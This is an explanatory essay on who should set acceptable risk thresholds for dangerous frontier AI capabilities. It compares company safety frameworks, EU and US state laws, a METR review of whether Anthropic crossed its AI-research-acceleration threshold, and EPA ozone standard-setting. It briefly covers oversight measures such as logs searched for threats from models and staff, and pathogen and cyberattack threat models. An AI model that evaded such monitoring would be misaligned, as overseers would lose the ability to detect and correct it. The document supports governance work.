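# Who should set acceptable risk thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities

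## What is a risk threshold, and why must someone choose it?

A risk threshold is a stated amount of risk above which an activity may not go ahead as planned. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so a complete threshold must cover both. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and rocket launches have used such limits for decades. The idea is much newer in artificial intelligence (AI), where it applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. An ability that helps a chemist find a medicine may also help a terrorist find a toxin, which is why these models need thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set out thresholds beyond which severe risks from their models would be intolerable without adequate countermeasures. They gave no figure, and each company could choose what kind of threshold to use.

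A month later, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) addressed the question in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and distinguished three things that people in the field still conflate.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. European Union law sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), while California and New York set it at 10^26, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). Developers can count operations easily and forecast them before training starts. But a small model may have a dangerous ability that a much larger one lacks, so Koessler and her co-authors would use computation only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

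A capability threshold is a specified model ability that triggers safeguards or a halt. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the developers' industry body, gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Testers can look for such an ability directly, but it is only a stand-in for risk, because the same ability does more damage when there are many willing attackers and defences are poor.

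A risk threshold is defined in terms of harm. One threshold might be that a model must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the yearly chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage. This risk is presumably what the public cares about, but no laboratory test measures it.

### From acceptable risk to a capability limit

The 2024 proposal tried to combine the strengths of the last two. It recommends that companies first define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then make decisions mainly by the capability thresholds. It argues that regulators should also work on defining risk thresholds, because they are ultimately the most legitimate actors to do so.

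Even when decisions rest on capabilities, it helps to set a risk threshold first. A capability threshold chosen on its own isn't tied to any particular level of risk. In 2024, companies mostly asked whether a capability could possibly lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that was. A risk threshold also helps keep limits consistent across fields. Expected deaths or dollars of damage can measure the risk from both cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas capability thresholds set separately may tolerate far more risk in one field than in the other. Finally, a company that has just finished an expensive model has a strong incentive to find its risks acceptable, and a limit written down beforehand makes that harder.

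Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, at least until risk estimates improve. Risk is hard to estimate because there have been few incidents, and because companies know what their models can do while governments hold the intelligence about who might attack. A company facing a numerical limit also has a motive to produce low estimates.

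The link between an acceptable risk and a capability limit is a risk model, a description of the chain from capability to harm with an estimate attached to each part. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build theirs from four factors:

- how many actors attempt a given kind of attack
- how many attempts each makes in a year
- how likely each necessary step is to succeed
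- how much damage a successful attack does

They first estimate these factors for a world with little or no AI, then ask experts how the factors would change if attackers had an AI model with a certain score on a certain test. The resulting risk model converts a test score into an amount of risk. It can also be used in reverse to find the test score at which an AI model would exceed a given risk limit, and that score can serve as the capability threshold.

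The chances of getting through each stage of an attack multiply, so a single ability can matter a lot. An attacker with an even chance at each of four stages succeeds one time in sixteen. If a model makes one of those stages certain, the chance of success doubles to one in eight.

### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose society accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly increase in the chance of a mass-casualty attack as the price of releasing a model. That is the risk threshold. Suppose also that analysts expect 50 attempts at such an attack each year. As long as success is rare, the yearly chance of at least one success is roughly the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds. So:

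allowed increase per attempt = accepted yearly increase ÷ attempts per year

= 1/10,000 ÷ 50

= 2 in a million

A model is over the limit if it adds more than about 2 in a million to each attempt's chance of success. If there were ten times as many attempts, 500 a year, the limit would fall to about 2 in 10 million, even though nobody had become more cautious.

The next step is to find the ability that corresponds to the allowance, which requires evidence about uplift, the increase in a person's chance of causing harm from using a model. For example, trials might indicate that uplift reaches 2 in a million once a model can reliably correct a novice's failed laboratory procedures. That ability then becomes the capability threshold. With 500 attempts, the threshold would have to be a weaker ability.

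Models can also change the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. If ten more people try each year because of the new model, the yearly risk rises by 1 in 10,000. That increase uses up the whole allowance, even if the model doesn't improve anyone's chance of success.

Only the first of these figures is a value judgement. The number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the effect of a given ability on that chance are estimates. They may be very bad estimates, but each has a right answer, and new evidence should change them. No evidence could show that 1 in 10,000 is correct and 1 in 1,000 is wrong, because that choice depends on how people weigh possible deaths against the model's benefits and the cost of making it safer.

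The division is not quite this clear. If experts cannot tell whether to expect 50 attempts or 500, someone has to decide how cautious to be in choosing which figure to plan for. Someone also has to choose the baseline. Analysts often count only marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond some starting point, such as the models already available. Koessler and colleagues warn that if the starting point includes what competitors will probably release, each company can behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

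If a company publishes only a capability threshold, outsiders can't tell how much risk it accepts. In the example, an allowance of 2 in a million per attempt could come from a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 with 50 attempts, or from a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 with 500 attempts. Two companies could therefore halt at the same capability even though one accepts ten times as much risk as the other.

A company that releases a model without stating a risk threshold still sets one, because it accepts whatever risk comes with the release. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes companies' risk thresholds as often implicit, visible only in responses such as restricting access or delaying deployment. The open questions are who sets the threshold and whether anyone else can see it.

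### Explicit limits in other industries

Aviation has the best-known explicit limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new airliners, sets it out in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document for manufacturers. Each failure that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less.

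The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the 1960s, when the British authorities certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They guessed that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of those, or one per 10 million hours. Checking that all the possible system failures together stayed under this total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share, one per billion flight hours. The tenth and the hundred are rough estimates, but the first step, treating the existing accident record as the standard to meet, was a value judgement.

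Even the FAA does not rely on this number alone. The binding rule requires that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. The one-in-a-billion figure is guidance for showing compliance, and the FAA does not consider it sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The agency has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record in service. Aviation, the industry AI researchers most often cite for its hard number, therefore uses that number much as Koessler and her co-authors would, to support judgement. It also has millions of flight hours to check the number against.

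British nuclear regulation uses two limits, while aviation uses one. Koessler and colleagues, citing the Office for Nuclear Regulation's 2020 figures, report that the risk of death to a member of the public, per plant per year, is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries with two such limits, operators whose risk falls between them must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

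Regulators disagree widely about how strict to be. For an accident that kills a thousand people, a survey that Koessler and her co-authors cite found acceptable yearly likelihoods ranging from 1 in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the activities, but a factor of 100,000 is hard to explain unless the two authorities also made different judgements about how much risk people should have to accept.

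### How far practice had followed by 2026

AI companies have adopted the last step of the 2024 proposal but largely skipped the first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers, which are published documents that state their capability thresholds and the safeguards tied to them. No company expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity, and none documented how it had arrived at a tolerance. OpenAI came closer than most. It defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept.

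Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most developers still used capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk. They described risk modelling for frontier AI as being at an early stage compared with other safety-critical fields. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) judged in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies had set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification.

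Anterola's group then tried the derivation themselves, multiplying the number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success. They completed a calculation for cyberattacks, using their own illustrative values for most of the inputs. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number. For now, it would therefore be very hard to replace the invented figures in the worked example above with real ones. A later section discusses how much that matters for a binding limit.

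The industry also cites ease of measurement as a reason to use capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum calls them an effective compromise, closer to harm than computation and easier to measure than risk. Another possible reason is that companies are reluctant to set risk thresholds, because a stated tolerance for deaths is much more uncomfortable to publish than a technical description of what a model can do. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts in late 2024 whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), respondents from the private sector averaged −0.08 and everyone else 0.70. Only about a fifth of the respondents who gave a sector worked in private companies, so the gap is suggestive at best.

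### Why air quality is a useful comparison

Aviation has an explicit limit, but its central number has stood since Concorde, so US air quality standards are a better record of how people fight over limits. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency, a presidential appointee, has set binding numerical limits on pollutants in outdoor air since 1971. The science is uncertain, and for some pollutants researchers know of no harmless concentration, so the agency cannot determine from studies alone where to set the limit. A stricter limit can cost industries and whole regions heavily, while a looser one leaves more people ill. For more than fifty years, companies, states and health groups have contested nearly every part of the process, including who sits on the advisory panel, how large a margin of safety to add and what a court may strike down. Anyone who sets a binding threshold for AI can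 expect the same arguments. The comparison is weakest on measurement, because monitors record how much soot is in the air and millions of people have already breathed it, whereas nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted catastrophes.

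## Who sets the thresholds for AI now?

AI developers mostly set the thresholds themselves. Legislatures in the European Union and the United States have set compute thresholds that determine which companies have legal duties, but not how dangerous a model may be. Each company writes its own capability thresholds, tests its own models against them and decides what to do about the results. The laws mainly require companies to publish those choices and follow them.

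### What three developers have written

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for the danger that AI could speed up AI research until new abilities arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, contains two tests, and passing either is enough. The first is whether Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is whether the company would "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. The policy compares that rate with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The second test also requires that automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling,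 and that further acceleration looks likely if the trend continues.

Doubling here means achieving in one year what would normally take two. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computation and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Because progress compounds, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The company distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity, which might not double the pace of progress.

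OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets two thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the lower threshold, "High", when its effect is like giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be a new generation of model arriving "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", with that pace sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) has a threshold for "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" but does not quantify it.

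A company improving its models at twice its old pace would therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold test. Under Google's wording, it could argue that it had or had not reached the threshold. The consequences of reaching each threshold explain some of the difference. OpenAI wrote that at its Critical level it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, so it has a reason to reserve that level for extreme cases. None of the three companies needed outside approval for these choices.

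The companies also judge the results. At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who carries out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. The board and the trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead rests heavily on marginal risk. The board must approve any changes to the policy, including its thresholds, after consulting the trust.

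At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees them. Google's own governance bodies review the argument that a model is safe enough to release. Outsiders often see only the verdict. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, the published summary for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model marks both AI research levels as "not reached".

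What happens after a crossing has become less definite at Anthropic. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI policy, describes the 2023 original as a commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the AI research threshold, its own plans include:

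- ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers
- logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for threats from both staff and models
- systematic tests of how its models behave and what drives that behaviour
- risk reports that at least one disinterested outside expert reviews

The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that neither users backed by a leading state nor its own most privileged insiders could use its models to become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It does promise to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

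### What governments require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to putting a public authority in charge. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public, but sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk. Developers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give their safety frameworks to the AI Office, the European regulator for these models.

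The Code's Safety and Security chapter regulates the form of a threshold but leaves its level to the developer. For each risk, the developer must define criteria for what it will accept, normally as tiers of model capability. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer must also justify the criteria, include a safety margin and go ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable.

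Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these developers. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw one. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office could therefore reject a company's criteria as too lax, but it would have to explain why without citing an official limit. That makes the argument harder to win against a company that knows far more about the model.

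California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no equivalent power of rejection. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model above the state's compute threshold. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the framework must cover "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. California has thus set how severe the harm must be but not what likelihood of it is acceptable. The severity level determines what companies must write about and doesn't oblige them to stop developing or deploying a model.

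A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. This gives developers an incentive to keep their thresholds vague, because the state can enforce a precise, strict threshold more easily than a promise to act "as appropriate". The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk helps a little, because it also covers companies with vague thresholds.

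New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers above the same revenue line will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect the same day. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An audit can find that a company ignored its threshold, but all three states let the developer decide whether the threshold is good enough.

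This deference is partly historical. Companies were already writing frameworks when legislators made them compulsory, and GovAI describes the company frameworks as a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules.

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments, which companies made by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines concern how companies organise their checks and do not settle how much risk a company may take, although the January standards could in principle address it.

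| | Who writes the threshold | Who judges a crossing | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves | The same two executives | Planned security, monitoring and outside review; a delay if the company has a clear lead |
| OpenAI | The company | Its leadership, on the advice of an internal group | Safeguards before release at High; a halt at Critical until the company specifies adequate safeguards |
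| Google DeepMind | The company | Its internal governance bodies | Stronger security, and a reviewed safety argument before release |
| EU | The developer, within the Code's rules on form | The developer; the AI Office can dispute the result | No release unless the developer finds the risk acceptable; possible fines or withdrawal |
| California, New York, Illinois | The developer | The developer; in Illinois, auditors check companies from 2028 | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation in California and New York |

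### How the frameworks score

If the law enforces whatever framework a company has written, the quality of that framework matters a great deal. Stelling and her co-authors, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, tried to measure this quality by scoring each of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and decides what is acceptable, what it does to reduce them and how it governs the process.

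Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve without developing new practices.

Every developer scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. No company explained how it set its tolerance, so readers cannot tell whether any of them consulted the public or a regulator first. Internal checks were also weak. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Anthropic, which scored 75%, was the only company to describe such a role in detail.

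The scores measure what companies promise in writing, which may be more or less than what they do. Some of the researchers had helped write the scheme used as the benchmark, so the low marks partly reflect one group's view of what a framework should contain. The study also came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the 34% applies to the earlier version. The finding on risk tolerance is more reliable than the rankings because anyone can check it against the frameworks.

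### Anthropic judges its own threshold

Anthropic's AI research threshold offers an unusually good view of a company judging itself, because an outside evaluator saw much of the private evidence.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied in part on a survey of how staff used its models. In May, METR (2026), a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also thought Anthropic's argument did not account for the chance of substantial acceleration at an earlier stage.

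Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and covered models up to 15 July. It listed an updated AI research threshold among the changes to Anthropic's policy, so the company had revised the test since last applying it. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

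The private version was less reassuring. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

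Neither party had a method that could distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The August verdict was therefore defensible. The problem was the public wording, which presented a near tie as a plain "no" and left out the sentence that would have alerted readers.

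Nobody had required Anthropic to seek a review of that report. The policy requires one only when a report covers a model over the AI research threshold and has significant redactions. The trust can request one at any time but had not done so, Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document. METR reviewed the section as part of a wider study. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave it access for that study to internal training data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff.

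METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. According to Brinsa, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. In the main analysis, a composite of many test scores rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

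A threshold of two lies near the middle of that range, so measurement alone could not settle whether it had been crossed. The result also depends on the baseline. METR subjectively estimated that AI caused roughly 80% of the increase. If the pace has doubled and that estimate is right, other causes such as hiring would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Progress would then be 2 times as fast as before, but only 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as expected today without AI. The policy requires a doubling relative to both the past rate and the expected rate, but does not make clear whether the expected rate should include those other causes. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides such questions of interpretation.

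Outsiders could not check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reported that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the study and urged Congress to obtain the full version.

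The day after METR published its assessment, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) went further. Cotra was on METR's staff but had not worked on the project or seen the private evidence. She compared the public findings with the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Zinner traced how its position changed in the documents it filed for investors. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that the threshold was met. It cited "our overall rate of progress" and its expectations for future models, not the performance of its current ones. A day earlier,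 it had written that it did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.

The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other about the company's pace, but they leave the consequences unclear. The policy requires outside review of significantly redacted reports on "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that cross the AI research threshold. If the company's pace has crossed the threshold but no individual model has, a strict reader could say that this requirement does not yet apply. Anthropic would have trouble defending that reading, because its separate list of plans for this threshold includes outside review. But Anthropic would choose which reading to use. In the filing, the company said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more.

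The filing also left out which future models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected and when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. So investors, whom securities law protects against misleading statements, were told of the decision in a more formal document than anyone else was.

### Expertise against self-judgement

The first argument for leaving thresholds to developers is that they know more about their models than outsiders do. Only Anthropic had the training data, the unreleased models and the researchers who could explain both. METR needed eleven weeks of unusual access to form an opinion. People without such access had mostly underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz recalls that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial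 speed-up. A regulator setting a threshold from public information might have made similar mistakes.

The other advantage of company-set thresholds is speed. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026, and a legislature could hardly keep up. A company can also act on forecasts. Test scores lag behind the research that produced them, so a rule that requires proof of a doubling would take effect late. The word "expect" in Anthropic's threshold allowed the company to act earlier.

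Expertise helps establish whether research has doubled in pace, but whether a doubling is the right place to act is a value judgement. Relying on expertise also does not require the company to be the only judge. METR was able to find weaknesses in the February report and misleading wording in the August one because Anthropic had shared what it knew. This suggests that an outside judge can gain a company's knowledge, at least when the company cooperates.

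The objection to self-judgement is that a company loses money if it finds that it has crossed a line and profits if it finds that it hasn't. Anthropic's conduct doesn't fit the simplest version of this objection, because it invited a critical evaluator in and then declared its threshold met while its own researchers and METR's were still unsure about the summer. But the declaration had few consequences for Anthropic. Its policy required security and monitoring work, much of which it wanted to do anyway, and a delay only if it had a clear lead. If meeting a threshold meant stopping development, far more money would depend on the same judgement, and the answer would still be somewhere between 1.1 and 2.9. The 2026 case provides almost no evidence about how a company would behave in that situation.

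Anthropic does not defend self-judgement as a permanent arrangement. It dropped its earlier approach, arguing that if one company paused, the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace. No company can solve that problem by writing a better threshold for itself. In its policy, Anthropic concludes that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which of their safety arguments are adequate.

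## Who decides US air quality limits in practice?

The United States already limits outdoor air pollution through the kind of outside authority that Anthropic recommends for AI. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), not the companies that pollute, sets the air quality standards (officially, the National Ambient Air Quality Standards). Congress wrote a general test into the Clean Air Act, and the EPA Administrator converts it into a number for each pollutant after hearing from scientists and the public. The Act gives the president no part in choosing that number, but in 2008 and again in 2011, the president's view decided what happened to a limit on ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

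### From a list of pollutants to a number

The Administrator must first list pollutants that come from "numerous or diverse" sources and contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The list currently has six pollutants, according to EPA's *Overview of the Environmental Protection Agency's Process for Reviewing the National Ambient* (2024): carbon monoxide, lead, nitrogen oxides, ozone, particulate matter and sulfur oxides. The Act provides for primary standards, which protect health, and secondary standards, which protect "welfare", a broad term that includes crops, forests, buildings and visibility.

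The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to these standards, wrote in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) that a primary standard must be "requisite to protect the public health". "Requisite" means sufficient but no stricter than necessary. The Administrator uses "judgment" to decide what level that is, and must allow "an adequate margin of safety" to cover inconclusive evidence and hazards that researchers have not yet found. The Administrator does not have to eliminate all risk and must not consider the cost of compliance, a ban that a later section examines. Congress required the Administrator to choose an acceptable risk but did not say how many people may still fall ill under a limit that passes the test.

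EPA scientists then review the research on the pollutant in an Integrated Science Assessment. Where the evidence allows, the agency also estimates how much harm would remain under the current limit and under alternatives. For ozone, researchers have had volunteers exercise for 6.6 hours while breathing known concentrations, and recorded the effects on their lungs. EPA combines those results with data on air quality and daily activity to simulate how many children in real cities would breathe harmful amounts if the air just met a given limit.

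In the policy assessment, EPA staff explain which limits the evidence could support, usually offering several options. EPA describes this document as a bridge between the science and the Administrator's judgement.

The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC), seven outside members whom the Administrator appoints, reviews drafts of all these assessments in public meetings, usually with help from a larger panel of specialists. It then recommends whether to change the limit. For nearly 30 years it did this quietly, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008), which advises Congress. Until 2006, once CASAC was satisfied with the staff's documents, it sent a "closure letter" and left the choice to the Administrator.

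Next, the Administrator drafts a proposal. The White House budget office circulates it to other agencies and reviews it, usually for about 90 days, under an executive order rather than the Clean Air Act. EPA records in a public file any changes it makes to the draft during this review. The public then generally has 45 to 90 days to comment. EPA must answer the significant comments, and the final version generally goes back to the White House before the Administrator signs it.

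The Administrator can reject CASAC's advice, but must publish the reasons if the decision "differs in any important respect" from the committee's recommendations. This duty makes it harder to present a political choice as the only conclusion the science allowed.

The finished standard specifies what to measure, how long to average the measurements, which statistic to calculate and the maximum allowed value of that statistic. EPA's *Timeline of Ozone National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)* lists a limit of 0.08 parts per million (ppm) in both 1971 and 1997, with a looser limit of 0.12 ppm in between. The 1971 limit covered all photochemical oxidants, including ozone, and allowed one hour a year above 0.08 ppm. The 1997 limit applied to eight-hour averages, disregarded the three worst days of each year and averaged the result over three years. This made it much easier to meet than the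 1971 limit, although the number was the same. An AI capability threshold stated as a test score would be just as hard to interpret without the test conditions.

### Limits on air and limits on polluters

An air quality standard defines clean air but does not directly restrict any factory or car. After setting one, EPA uses monitoring data to identify the areas that violate it. State and local governments then have three years to write plans for reducing the pollution. Areas that violate an ozone standard have 3 to 20 years to meet it, depending on how bad their air is (Congressional Research Service, *Ozone Air Quality Standards*, April 2008). EPA separately limits emissions from sources such as new cars and power plants, but states decide much of how to make the remaining cuts.

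This division allows the Administrator to decide how clean the air should be without also deciding who must clean it up. A new limit can put hundreds of counties in violation without immediately shutting anything down. An AI threshold that blocks a release would have immediate consequences, so the person judging whether a model had crossed it would be under more pressure.

Enforcement also depends on measurement, which is incomplete. In 2008, only 639 of the roughly 3,000 US counties had ozone monitors.

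### Why EPA chose 0.075 in 2008

The 1997 ozone limit was 0.08 ppm, but EPA's rounding of the readings effectively allowed 0.084. The agency began reviewing the limit in September 2000. Its staff concluded that the evidence called the limit into question and suggested considering a new one from somewhat below 0.080 ppm down to 0.060. CASAC's ozone panel found "no scientific justification" for keeping the old limit and unanimously recommended a new one between 0.060 and 0.070 ppm.

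On 12 March 2008 the Administrator, Stephen Johnson, chose 0.075. This tightened the limit substantially, raising the number of counties in violation from 85 to 345 on the latest data. EPA estimated that meeting the new limit might prevent 260 to 2,300 premature deaths in 2020. But it was weaker than any limit in the panel's range, so Johnson had to explain his choice.

In EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone* (2008), Johnson wrote that he generally agreed with the panel about what the evidence meant, but he gave less weight to two parts of it. He thought the few laboratory studies that had reported effects at 0.060 ppm were too limited to base the standard on. The panel had also relied on EPA's risk estimates, which predicted health benefits down to the lowest concentration the agency had considered, about 0.064 ppm. Johnson considered those estimates too uncertain to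 show that the standard had to be 0.070 ppm or lower.

One of Johnson's comparisons shows the value judgement unusually clearly. EPA had simulated ozone exposure in twelve cities. In a simulation based on 2002, about 2% of asthmatic schoolchildren would encounter ozone at 0.070 ppm or more with a limit of 0.070 ppm, compared with about 5% with a limit of 0.075 ppm. Johnson judged that this was not "an appreciable difference from a public health perspective", given the uncertainty in the estimates. A simulation based on 2004 gave much lower figures, from zero to 0.6%, which supports his point about uncertainty. But someone else could have looked at the same simulations and decided that a possible doubling of the number of exposed children justified the stricter limit.

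The American Lung Association and several environmental groups asked for a stricter limit of 0.060 or below, arguing that it would provide a more adequate margin of safety. Industry groups wanted to keep the old limit and said the risk assessment was too speculative to justify a change. Johnson wrote that there was "no bright line" and that the choice was "clearly a public health policy judgment entrusted to the Administrator". He added that the panel's range appeared to mix science with policy. He was probably right, because whether to protect people against an effect seen in only a few studies depends partly on how cautious to be. A federal court later upheld his primary limit.

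### The president and the welfare limit

Johnson had less control over the secondary standard. Ozone damages plants cumulatively over a growing season, so a limit on eight-hour peaks can miss harm from months of moderate pollution. EPA staff therefore proposed a seasonal index that would add up daytime exposure over three months and give more weight to high concentrations. CASAC's panel agreed unanimously that the standard should take this form. In June 2007 EPA proposed two options for the secondary standard, either the seasonal index or a limit identical to the primary standard.

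The dispute peaked in the week before 12 March 2008, the deadline EPA had accepted in settling a lawsuit. On 6 March Susan Dudley, head of the White House office that reviews regulations, sent EPA a memorandum objecting to the seasonal standard. Marcus Peacock, EPA's deputy administrator, defended it the next day. *White House Interferes with Smog Rule*, an article by OMB Watch, an advocacy group that monitored the budget office, reports his reply that the law did not let EPA consider costs in setting this standard. It also describes EPA talking points from 11 March indicating that Johnson intended to adopt the seasonal standard.

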